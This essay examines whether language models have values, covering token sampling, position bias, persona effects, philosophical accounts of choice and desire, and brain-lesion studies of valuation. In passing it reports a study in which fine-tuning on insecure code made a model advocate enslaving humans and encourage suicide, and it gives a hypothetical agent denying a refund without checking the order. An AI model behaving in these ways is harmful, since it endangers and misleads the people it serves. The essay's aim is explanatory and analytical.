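# Do language models have values? Choice, preference and next-token prediction

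## What is being asked, and of which systems

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do systems that write code or answer customers with little supervision. Researchers who offer the models choices find regular patterns in what they pick, but disagree about what the patterns show. One view is that a program that predicts text wants nothing, whatever it outputs, and another is that anything that settles on one option out of several must have values. The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it is about the word "value", which people use for at least four different things.

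In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices of this kind. In one experiment, the prompt offers two tasks of the same type, such as two lists of words to sort alphabetically, one twice as long as the other. The model has to write its choice, A or B, on the first line of its reply and then do that task. Suppose list A has 10 words, list B has 20, and the reply begins with "A". Did the model prefer the shorter list?

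The letter alone doesn't show whether the model prefers the short list. Several of the 20 models lean heavily toward one position, whichever option is there. The most extreme, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, favoured the first option 257-fold when the options were pieces of professional work. Models can also favour the letter itself. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites earlier work that found a lean toward "A" across 43 models, even with the options in random order. At a minimum, then, the model should still choose the short list when it moves to slot B. We might also require that it make the same choice when the question is reworded, or that it take some trouble to get the short list when answering "A" is no longer enough. How much to require depends on what "prefer" means, which is easier to discuss once it is clear where the letter comes from.

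### How the letter comes out

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the calculation. The network turns the whole text so far into one list of numbers. It also holds a list of the same length for each token, which doesn't change after training. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a small fixed offset for that token. The text's list changes with every prompt, so the token "A" can have a high logit after one question and a low one after another.

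Logits can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If only "A" and "B" are in play, with logits a and b, then

P("A") = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that belongs to whoever runs the model. Take a = 2, b = 1 and T = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and "A" gets a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%.

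The next step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the reply would begin with "A" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 27 replies in 100 would begin with "B". According to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), sampling is the usual method because greedy text is generic and repetitive. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of unit length, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability; greedy decoding takes the longest piece. The temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. At T = 0.5 the 73% for "A" rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers that setting usually switches to greedy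 or near-greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1. At that setting, a model with the logits above would have "chosen" the longer list in more than a quarter of the trials, with no change to the network. Each answer is a single random sample, so a preference, if there is one, has to show in the probabilities.

Even the probabilities combine a lean toward the short list with a lean toward "A". Suppose the lists are swapped, so that the short one is now B, and the logits are 1.8 for "A" and 1.2 for "B". "A" led by 1.0 before the swap and leads by 0.6 after it. If the two leans add, the lean toward "A" is 0.8 (the average of the two leads) and the lean toward the short list is 0.2 (half their difference). Without the lean toward "A", the short list wins with a probability of only 55%, so most of the lead that gave it 73% had nothing to do with list length. Because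 "A" came first both times, the swap can't show whether the letter or the position caused the lean toward "A", but it removes the effect of both.

Wang and colleagues randomise which option appears as A, and when scoring questions and professional tasks, they also fit a separate term for position across all the trials. The preference that remains after this correction can still be real. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that position matters mainly when the two options are close in worth, as estimated from the model's choices. Position therefore behaves like a tie-breaker, but a lean of 257 to 1 is hard to describe as tie-breaking.

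Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. The letter they choose then depends on all the tokens sampled before it, so a different token early on can change the answer. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, such models favored options in a particular position less than half as strongly, on average, as models that answered immediately. They suggest that the extra text may let a model consider both options more fully.

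### Which system is making the choice

The phrase "language model" covers systems that differ in ways that matter here.

A base model is the product of pretraining, which adjusts a network to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next in an enormous amount of existing text. Jurafsky and Martin use the unfinished sentence "The professor said that" as an example. If most of the professors in the training text are men, the model may rank "he" above "she" as the next word, but few people would say that it wants professors to be men. Given the prompt about the two word lists, a base model might answer "A". It might just as easily invent a Task C, because documents with two numbered tasks often contain a third.

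Developers make a post-trained model by training the base model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of replies to the same prompt, labelled, usually by a person, to show which to accept and which to reject. At this last stage they often use reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automatic check scores the model's output with a number called a reward. Training then makes outputs of the kind that received high rewards more probable. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this description, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A base model is also a policy, even though no reward shaped it, so calling a model a policy does not settle whether it is pursuing anything.

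Wang and colleagues tested post-trained assistants and had no access to the underlying base models. They say they cannot tell which preferences come from pretraining and which from later stages.

Post-training also raises the question of whose preference it is. By default a chatbot writes as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make the same network write as another character, and the choices change with the character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a prompted "evil" persona whose ranking of tasks was, overall, slightly opposed to the assistant's. "The model prefers the short list" might then be true of the assistant but false of other characters the same network can produce.

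An agent system is a language model connected to tools and memory and run in a loop. The model writes some tokens, a program reads them as an action (look up an order, edit a file), and the result is added to the text that the model sees next. Hydari and Iqbal give a made-up case of a customer who wants a refund. There are four candidate tokens for the next action, and at temperature 1 the token for looking up the order has a probability of 64%, while the token for denying the request has 2%. So in about two runs out of 100, the agent denies the refund without looking anything up, and its later steps start from that denial. A single action is therefore as unreliable a guide as a single letter. But the loop also makes it possible to observe whether the system finds another route to a result when one fails, which an isolated letter cannot show.

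### Four things called "value"

Consider a coin-sorting machine. Coins roll down a track past a row of holes, each a little wider than the last, and drop through the first one that fits. The widths of the holes settle where a coin goes. They are the machine's *selection criterion*: whatever in a system settles which option comes out. The blogger apxhard, in *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, has this sense in mind when he defines a value system as anything that narrows many possible outcomes down to the one that actually happens, and he applies the definition to game-playing programs, investing algorithms and language models alike. Our model meets the definition without effort. The logits and the decoding rule settled on "A", and they would still count as its selection criterion if it answered "A" to every question anyone ever asked it. (With sampling,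 so would the random draw.)

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes that stays the same when the question is reworded or the options change places. A shopper with such a ranking who takes apples over pears and pears over plums will also take apples over plums, whichever shelf they are on and whatever the sign above them calls them. Choice theorists write i ≻ j for "i is preferred to j". No single ranking fits a cycle (apples over pears, pears over plums, plums over apples). If a model answers "A" and A is the short list, the answer expresses an ordering only if the model still picks the short list when it moves to B and when the prompt describes it differently. One ranking per model may be too simple, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings account for the choices better than one does. In those experiments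 every item had a randomly assigned identifier, so that a bias toward a particular label would not be mistaken for a preference between items.

Something can rank options without acting on the ranking, as a printed price list does. A *motivating desire* is a state that makes a system act to bring an outcome about, and act differently when the means to it change. Thirst is an example. A thirsty animal walks to the waterhole, takes another path if a fence blocks the first, digs if the hole has dried up, and stops when it has drunk. To test whether such a desire lies behind the model's answer "A", we would have to change what it takes to get the short list, perhaps by making the model ask for it or search a folder for it. If the model switches to whatever now gets the short list, that is evidence of a desire. If it keeps printing "A" even though the prompt makes clear that "A" no longer gets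 the short list, that is evidence against one.

An *endorsed value* is a standard that someone holds themselves to and uses to judge their own desires. A smoker who has decided to quit may still crave cigarettes, and the craving still acts on her as a desire, but she disowns it because it conflicts with such a standard. A model would have an endorsed value if, for example, it leaned toward short lists, held that it ought to do whichever task was more useful to the person asking, and corrected the lean for that reason. Writing "I care about being useful" is not enough, since a base model will also produce that sentence when given a suitable prompt.

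None of the four definitions mentions experience. Thirst presumably feels like something to the animal, but it counts as a motivating desire on this definition because of what it does, and a system could meet the definition whether or not it has experiences. Values in these senses therefore do not by themselves imply consciousness. Wang and colleagues likewise use "preference" to describe behaviour in their results, and take no position on subjective experience or moral status.

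### The two claims

The first claim is that a predictor has no preferences. Training made the network good at giving high probability to the text that comes next. When it outputs "A", it is in effect predicting that a text like this one continues with "A". Predicting a choice is different from making one, just as a meteorologist can forecast rain without hoping for it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, and denies that next-token prediction is a goal at all.

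The second claim is that a chooser must have values. The model printed "A" when it could have printed "B" or something unrelated. Something in the system put "A" ahead of every other output, and on this view whatever does that is a value, even if nobody designed it and the system never mentions it.

Both claims have an obvious weakness. The first infers what goes on inside a network from what it was trained to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that this confuses two levels. It points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working through a sum is thinking about the sum. This is a good objection to the word "only" in "it only predicts text". It shows that the training objective can't rule out a desire inside the network, but it doesn't show that there is one.

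The second claim is true as long as "value" means a selection criterion, but in that sense it is equally true of the coin sorter. A defender of the first claim could accept it and still deny that the model *wants* the short list. The two sides disagree only when someone infers from "something settled the output" that "the system cares how things turn out".

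## The argument that choosing requires values

People who think that a chooser must have values seldom write the argument out. In full, it has four steps.

1. To choose is to settle on one of several options.
2. Something must settle which option it is.
3. Whatever settles it ranks the options.
4. Whatever ranks options is a value.

If all four hold, anything that chooses has values, including a language model that answers "A" to a question about two word lists.

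apxhard gets there faster. On his definition, anything that settles the outcome is already a value system, so he has no need to show that it ranks anything. He applies this to people as well as programs: a person who opens her mouth could produce any sequence of words, and whatever in her selects one of them is a value system. He doesn't stop at speakers. The laws of physics select the actual future from all the possible ones, so he calls them a value system too.

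He holds this as part of a view that goodness belongs to the structure of the world. But on that view, a stone that falls instead of hovering also expresses a value, and calling a language model a value system tells us as little about the model as it would about the coin sorter. A more informative conclusion needs the third and fourth steps, and some very simple cases raise serious problems for both.

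### A die, a table, a thermostat and a donkey

A rolled die comes to rest on one of six faces, so by the first step of the argument it has chosen, though few people would put it that way. The speed and angle of the throw and the bounce off the table determine the result, and none of these ranks the faces. Saying that four "ranked first" when the die shows four only restates the result, and the next roll will probably give a different ranking. We can always assign numbers to outcomes so that whatever happened scores highest, which is a reason not to read much into such a ranking.

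A loaded die is a harder case. Suppose a weight inside makes it land on six half the time. The faces then have a stable order of probability, with six at the top, whoever throws the die. The softmax produces something similar for a model's next token. The weight therefore ranks the options, but the last step of the argument, from a ranking to a value, is doubtful because nobody thinks the die cares about sixes.

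A program could store one answer for each question in a table, and its answers about fruit could form a cycle: apples over pears, pears over plums, plums over apples. It would settle every choice the same way each time, but no ranking would fit its answers. Someone could instead fill the table with what a shopper with firm tastes would take. The answers would then follow a ranking, but the ranking would be the shopper's, and the table would have no answer for a fruit she never considered.

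A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It comes closest of these devices to having a motivating desire, because it keeps acting on the room until the room is warm. The definition also requires a system to act differently when the means change, which the thermostat does poorly. It runs the heating for longer if someone leaves a window open, and it keeps signalling to the boiler even when the boiler is broken.

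A hungry donkey, unlike the machines, certainly wants something. In a well-known example, it stands exactly midway between two identical bales of hay and, with no reason to prefer either, stays where it is and starves. The example is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although it doesn't appear in his known writings. A real donkey would eat from one of the bales, perhaps because its head was already turned slightly to the left or because a fly landed on its right ear. That would break the tie, but the donkey would still have no reason to prefer either bale.

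A defender of the argument can answer that the donkey eats only because it wants food. That is a fair reply, and close to the Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But wanting food explains only why the donkey takes a bale, not why it takes the left one. With the two word lists, we likewise needed to explain why the model answered "A" rather than "B". And the die lands on one of its options without wanting anything.

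### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, is the standard treatment of the donkey's situation. In their usage, a person *chooses* when a difference in her preferences determines what she takes, and *picks* when she is indifferent between the options and takes one anyway. Someone who wants tomato soup and faces forty identical tins chooses the soup but picks the tin. People pick constantly, and taking a particular tin doesn't reveal a hidden preference for it.

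The distinction shows that the first step of the argument is ambiguous. If "choose" means settling on an option in any way, including by picking, the first step is true but the third is false, because shoppers and donkeys settle on things they don't rank above the alternatives. If "choose" means taking what one prefers, the third step is true by definition. But then nobody can apply the argument to a language model without first showing that the model prefers something, which is the point in dispute.

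The meaning of "value" shifts in the same way. In the second step, it means only a selection criterion, which is whatever settles the outcome. The third step needs a preference ordering, which is a stronger requirement, since the table with the cycle of fruits has a selection criterion but no ordering. The conclusion sounds important because people take "values" to mean desires or standards that someone endorses. A loaded die has neither, even though its faces have a stable order. A particular system might have all of these, but the fact that it produced an option doesn't show that it does.

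### A better version of the argument

The defender can do better by dropping the claim about choosing in general and asking what could explain a particular *pattern* of choices.

Suppose a model chooses the shorter of two lists in 95 pairs out of 100. It has not seen any of the lists before, the shorter one is sometimes A and sometimes B, and the wording of the question varies. Random selection would pick the shorter list about 50 times. The model can't be relying on a table of stored answers either, because there are far too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different sequences of just ten tokens. So the model must compute something about each new pair that is related to length or effort, and consistently favor the shorter list on that basis. This looks quite a lot like a preference for less work.

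This is a serious argument, and unlike the four steps it depends on evidence. Choices that stay sensible in new situations are good evidence of an ordering, but weak evidence of a desire. A spell-checker, for example, offers sensible corrections for misspellings that nobody has made before, so it must contain a general rule, and that rule even ranks the candidates. We don't conclude that it wants us to spell well, mainly because it does nothing else toward that end. It doesn't resist being switched off or try to correct what we type in another window. People also built in the standard that makes its corrections sensible.

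A language model might also choose the shorter of two chores because it learned from its training text that people usually do, and is continuing that pattern. The pattern would carry over to new lists just as well as a preference of the model's own.

apxhard makes two observations that suit this version of the argument better than his definition does. One is that somebody selected every sentence in the training text over other things they could have written, so a model that continues such text well must have picked up something of what guided the selection. The other concerns an experiment in which researchers trained a model further to write insecure code. The model then began to say that humans should be enslaved and encouraged people to kill themselves. apxhard infers that one general representation of value lies behind the model's behaviour in both areas, and that the narrow training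 reversed it.

When training on code changes what a model writes about human beings, it is reasonable to guess that its behavior in both areas has a shared cause, but that cause needn't be the model's own values. The network might represent a type of character who would sabotage a customer's code and also say vile things, much as a novelist can represent a villain in detail without being one. The training might then have made the model write as that character more often.

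### Whether sampling can be choosing

The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026) defends the opposite position in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues mainly that language models are not moral agents, and discusses choice as part of that argument. Moral responsibility, he argues, requires an agent whose actions express commitments. Commitment requires both intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something *for the agent itself*, and the ability to take an action as one's own. Together these amount to the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. In his view, language models have neither, so they aren't responsible for anything.

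Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality by comparing a thermometer with a person. A display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought has a meaning for her. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, which looks a little like choosing, but he describes it as a random draw from a learned distribution, which makes the output unpredictable without making anyone its author. He extends the point to models that reason before answering. Such a model may generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent, but in his view this doesn't mean it understands them as competing reasons.

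Keshet is surely right about randomness. The random draw is just another roll of the die, and nobody should look for a model's preferences in it. But his argument depends less on sampling than the title suggests, because he would still deny that the model chooses under greedy decoding, where there is no draw.

The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality and ownership of what they do. Keshet supports this claim partly by describing how models are trained. In this description, a model learns to predict the next token of human text from the real previous tokens, never from its own outputs, and sampling happens only after training. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from replies it has sampled. Reinforcement learning doesn't show that a model owns its actions, but it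 does mean that the argument fits base models better than the assistants people talk to.

He also draws on philosophy, taking from John Searle the view that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and from Stevan Harnad the worry that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect to the world. Functionalists disagree, holding that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role (what causes it, what it causes and how it combines with other states), whatever it is made of. On their view, a network would want something if one of its states played the role that wanting plays in us.

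Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. A functionalist can agree, because functionalism concerns the roles that states play *inside* the system. The table that copies a shopper's answers matches her on every listed question, but nothing inside it works as her tastes do. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realized. If so, some organisation of matter produces it in brains, and he needs to explain what that organisation is and why a network can't have it. Calling the network "statistical" doesn't explain this, since statistics can describe neurons too.

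Keshet also sets a very high standard for choice. A dog that walks past its food to get to its water bowl has chosen in the ordinary sense, but nobody holds it morally responsible. If Keshet's argument works, it shows that a language model doesn't choose in the way that makes someone answerable for a choice, which is close to saying that it has no endorsed values. A model could lack those and still have an ordering or a desire. One of his examples could be tested. He says that a model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. If a model identified the conflict unprompted and resolved it the same way in new cases, that would be evidence against his claim.

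### Options that no common scale ranks

A chooser with plenty of values may still be unable to rank its options. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued for this, and Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains her argument with a choice between two desserts. Suppose you can have apple pie or lemon sorbet, only taste matters, and you have tried both. Neither tastes better to you. If they tasted equally good, a small improvement to one should make you prefer it to the other. Yet you might well prefer pie with whipped cream to plain pie and still not prefer it to the sorbet.

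You prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equal, you would also prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet. You don't, so the plain pie and the sorbet aren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Buridan's donkey, by contrast, has two equal bales, so adding a handful of hay to the left one would settle its choice.

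Goodman reports Chang's view that a person can choose sensibly between options on a par by putting her will behind one of them, which creates a new reason. Someone who commits herself to a career in music, for example, then has a reason to practise. If this is right, the third step of the argument has the order backwards in such cases, because the ranking comes from the choice. This doesn't show that anyone can choose without values, since a person torn between two careers already cares about many things.

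Some philosophers reject the fourth relation. They think that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang calls this a minority view and sets it aside. He asks what happens when a machine faces such options. One of his examples is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings.

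A program that optimises has to combine price and architecture into one score. Suppose Lisbon gets 8 for price and 5 for architecture, Barcelona gets 5 and 8, and the two criteria have equal weight. Both cities then score 6.5. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its price score rises to 8.2, its overall score becomes 6.6 and it wins. Any small improvement breaks the tie, so the program has treated the cities as equal, like the bales of hay, because a single score can't represent them as on a par.

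Wang suggests a way round this, though only in concept. The program would have several scoring rules with somewhat different weights, and it would count as having a preference only when all of them agree. A rule that puts 60% of the weight on price gives Lisbon 6.8 and Barcelona 6.2, while a rule that puts 60% on architecture reverses those scores. The rules still disagree after the small price cut, when Lisbon gets about 6.3 on the second rule and Barcelona gets 6.8. So the program can register that the choice is hard, and it could pick at random. But Wang thinks it can't resolve the choice as people sometimes do, by rethinking what they want until they have a preference.

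Wang treats language models separately. He says that a model that recommends Lisbon is role-playing a decision-maker by predicting tokens, not choosing between holidays, and that it has no aim of its own, such as eating seafood or saving money. He extends this to models that take actions directly, since they produce their outputs in the same way. This seems too quick. A travel agent who books Lisbon for a client has chosen it over Barcelona, even if she doesn't want the seafood herself. She wants to satisfy the client or finish work on time. Whether a language model has any aim of that sort is an open question, and the fact that it produces tokens one at a time doesn't settle it.

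His warning about probabilities is more useful. A model that gives "Lisbon" and "Barcelona" 50% each might be indifferent, uncertain about the facts, or facing something like a hard choice. To tell parity from indifference, one would at least have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changes. Even then, Wang argues, behaviour alone can't fully separate the two.

### People with impaired valuation

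If choosing requires values, people whose ability to value things is damaged should have trouble choosing. The relevant patients have injuries to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. In brain scans of healthy people, activity there rises and falls with how much they value what they are looking at.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes offering a patient with this kind of damage two dates for his next appointment, a few days apart. The man spent most of half an hour going through the arguments for each date, including his other engagements, how close the date was to them, and what the weather might be like. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and left. An earlier patient of Damasio's, known as EVR, would drive along a single street for hours trying to decide on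 a restaurant.

Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposes that when we consider an option, we get a bodily feeling that reflects how similar things turned out before, and that these feelings rule out most of the options before we start to reason. Without them, nothing stops the reasoning. On this account, the patient behaves like someone who only calculates costs and benefits, and many people have taken the story to show that nobody can decide without emotion.

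The story is too little evidence for that conclusion, since it describes one man making one appointment. He clearly cared about something, because he counted a clash with another engagement as a drawback. The two dates were probably about equally good, so this was a case for picking. Most people in his position would notice after a minute that the choice hardly mattered and say "the Tuesday". He may have lacked the ability to see that further thought wasn't worth the time. The main experimental support for the hypothesis is a card game in which players learn to avoid decks that lose money. Tiago Maia and James McClelland showed in 2004 that players who do well can usually say which decks are better, so they may not need a bodily signal to guide them.

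Card games also mix valuation with risk and learning. To isolate valuation, Fellows and Farah asked people which thing they preferred in each of many pairs (*The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, 2007). They compared 21 people with frontal damage, which was ventromedial in only some of them, with 19 healthy people. Those with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves significantly more often than the healthy group, while those with frontal damage elsewhere performed normally.

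Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, ran a larger version with 15 ventromedial patients, 8 people with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Each category (fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies) had 12 pictures, shown in all 66 pairs. The researchers worked out each person's ranking from how often they chose each picture, then counted the choices that went against it. The ventromedial patients made more of these inconsistent choices than either of the other groups. Patients with damage on both sides of the brain averaged 40 inconsistent choices out of 330 (12%), and those with damage on one side averaged about 24 (7%), although with so few people that difference could be due to chance. The three groups didn't differ significantly when judging which line was longer or which man looked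 older.

The patients decided about as fast as everyone else and, like them, were generally quicker when the two pictures were far apart in their ranking. If damage made all the pictures seem equally attractive, the patients would be picking, and the distance between two pictures should make little difference to their speed. If they were answering impulsively, they should be quick on every trial. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues think the results fit best with patients attaching values to the pictures and comparing them normally, but with values that shift from one trial to the next. None of this looks like the man with the diary, though the patients were told to choose as quickly as possible, which may have cut short any dithering.

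In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) offered people combinations of two real snacks in varying amounts. They checked the choices against a rule from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if you take combination X when you could have had Y, you shouldn't later take Y when you could have had more than X. Only choices that obey the rule are consistent with maximising some fixed measure of value. People with ventromedial damage were more likely to break it. This result isn't fully separate from Henri-Bhargava's, because seven of the 15 patients in that study had also taken part in this one.

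*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) showed that these findings don't support the idea that the patients have lost their preferences, or at least any coherent ones. Someone who contradicts herself might have a stable cycle in her preferences, like the one in the fruit table. Or she might have a coherent ranking each time she chooses, but one that changes slightly between occasions. Counting contradictions can't distinguish these possibilities, and patients in the earlier studies had chosen between the items in each pair only once.

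Yu and colleagues asked about each pair 15 times, with 13 ventromedial patients, 10 people with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. The options were artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. If every choice comes from *some* ranking, even one that changes from trial to trial, the probabilities must obey an inequality for any three options:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Someone with a strong cycle might take x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z only 10% of the time. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, well over the limit. None of the 39 tests, three for each ventromedial patient, showed a significant violation. The only people who violated the model were four healthy participants and one with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe.

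Someone who chose by flipping a coin would also satisfy the inequality, because if every probability is 50%, the sum is 0.5. So the inequality rules out cycles, but it doesn't show that anyone prefers anything. Other results in the study do show preferences. Several of the patients with the most contradictions still chose the same item all 15 times for certain pairs. In a separate set of items, where participants saw each pairing only once, the ventromedial patients went against their own ranking in 9.9% of choices, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would have gone against the resulting ranking in about 23% or 24% of choices, so the patients were far from choosing at random.

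So these patients do choose, though somewhat erratically. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, describes the inconsistency as small where researchers find it at all, and adds that the patients can still make decisions readily. This would be strong evidence that people can choose without valuing anything if the damaged region were the brain's only source of value, but it almost certainly isn't. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, cite evidence against a very general role for the region and suggest that it contributes to one particular kind of value comparison. According to *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, damage can make people more responsive to reward as well as less, and deeper structures called the basal ganglia may calculate expected rewards on their own.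 Nobody in these studies lacked values altogether, so the results don't show what such a person would do.

A different experiment comes closer to separating choice from wanting. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* describes patients with ventromedial damage who had learned which actions brought which food. The researchers then let them eat one of the foods until they were full of it. Healthy people stop working for a food at that point, but the patients kept choosing the actions that produced it. They had learned the actions normally, rated the food's pleasantness normally, and could say that they had gone off it. Their choice had become a habit, which is a selection criterion, but one that no longer depended on what they wanted.

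Other patients show the reverse gap. After damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, some people sit for hours doing nothing and report having nothing on their mind, yet answer questions and carry out quite complicated tasks when someone asks. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called this a loss of psychic self-activation. The evidence is mostly case reports, few of which measure preferences carefully. Still, these patients can decide when prompted, so in humans, at least, the ability to choose can survive the loss of the ability to start things. This is relevant to chatbots because people sometimes cite the fact that a chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it as proof that it has no preferences.

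## What counts as a desire, and what would have it

Someone who sits for hours doing nothing and then answers a question sensibly can obviously choose. Whether he still wants anything is harder to say, because it depends on what a desire is. Philosophers have several accounts of desire, and each suggests something to check in a machine.

### A shopper and a detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round the shops with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might end up the same. But if the man has bought margarine when his list says butter, he corrects the mistake by changing what is in his basket, whereas a detective who has written "butter" has to change what he wrote.

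Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a short guide to the literature, uses this distinction to introduce the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that motivation always requires a desire. If you believe there is beer in the fridge, we can't tell what you will do until we know whether you want a beer.

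The Humean theory is much of the reason it seems plausible that a predictor wants nothing. Pretraining corrects a network the way the detective corrects his paper. When the prediction and the text disagree, training changes the network, not the text. At best, the result is something like a large stock of beliefs, which on this theory would never move the network to act.

A shopping list and a record of what was bought can be word for word the same, so the difference must lie in how someone uses them. A network may have learned what passing tests look like just by predicting programmers' text. If an agent system then keeps editing a program until its tests pass, that knowledge has started to work like a shopping list. The Humean test for a desire is whether the system changes the world to match the state when the two differ.

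Rationalist critics deny that action always requires a separate desire. Suppose a woman remembers that she promised to return a book and takes it back. A Humean will say that she must have wanted to keep her promise. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), replies that such a desire may simply follow from the fact that the reason moved her, in which case it doesn't explain why she acted. Other critics think that some mental states, which they call "besires", are both beliefs and desires.

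A rationalist would test a machine by checking whether a new fact can change what it does when nobody has given it a relevant goal. We might tell an agent system that the folder it is about to delete holds someone's only wedding photographs. If it stops, a Humean will say it had a desire to avoid harm, while a rationalist may say that recognising the fact was enough to make it stop. The experiment can't settle that dispute, but on both views the fact has to change what the system does.

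### Dispositions and the intentional stance

Dispositional accounts define a desire by what a system tends to do. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. A man who wants coffee and wrongly believes that the café is open will walk to the café. Likewise, a model that wants the short list should look wherever it believes the list is, even if it is wrong. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, uses "want" similarly, for an AI that reliably steers toward an outcome and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

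Warren Quinn's example of "Radioman" suggests that Stalnaker's definition is too easy to satisfy. Radioman turns on every radio he finds switched off, but he doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. He seems to have a desire by that definition. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants anything, though the difference hardly matters to someone trying to keep the radios off.

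We can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will play sensibly. Daniel Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance, and he holds that any system it predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, consider the worry that thermometers would then have beliefs and desires too. They answer on Dennett's behalf that the stance has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and that talk of desires adds nothing to our understanding of a thermometer.

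A desire could explain why a language model chooses the short list, but so could copying what people usually do. To use Dennett's test, we would need a case where the two explanations predict different choices, such as a model with a taste that people in its training text rarely express.

Even then, successful prediction may be too weak a standard. We can easily predict the table that stores a shopper's answers by pretending that it likes apples. Shea's *Representation and Agency* contrasts approaches based on patterns of behaviour with realist ones, which require the system to contain actual representations and calculate with them, a requirement the table would fail.

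### Reward and pleasure

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder based another account on how animals learn. He proposed that, roughly, you want something if your representation of it contributes to the signal that reinforces what you have been doing. If a girl wants her father's approval, seeing him smile triggers this signal in her brain, and she becomes more likely to repeat whatever made him smile. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later developed the idea together. On their view, desires typically cause actions and pleasure, but their link to learning makes them desires.

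This favours post-trained models less than it might seem to. Many of them have been through reinforcement learning, but the reward usually comes from outside the network, and separate software uses it to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The system that treats a good reply as a reward is therefore the whole training set-up, not the network alone. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed and the signal stops.

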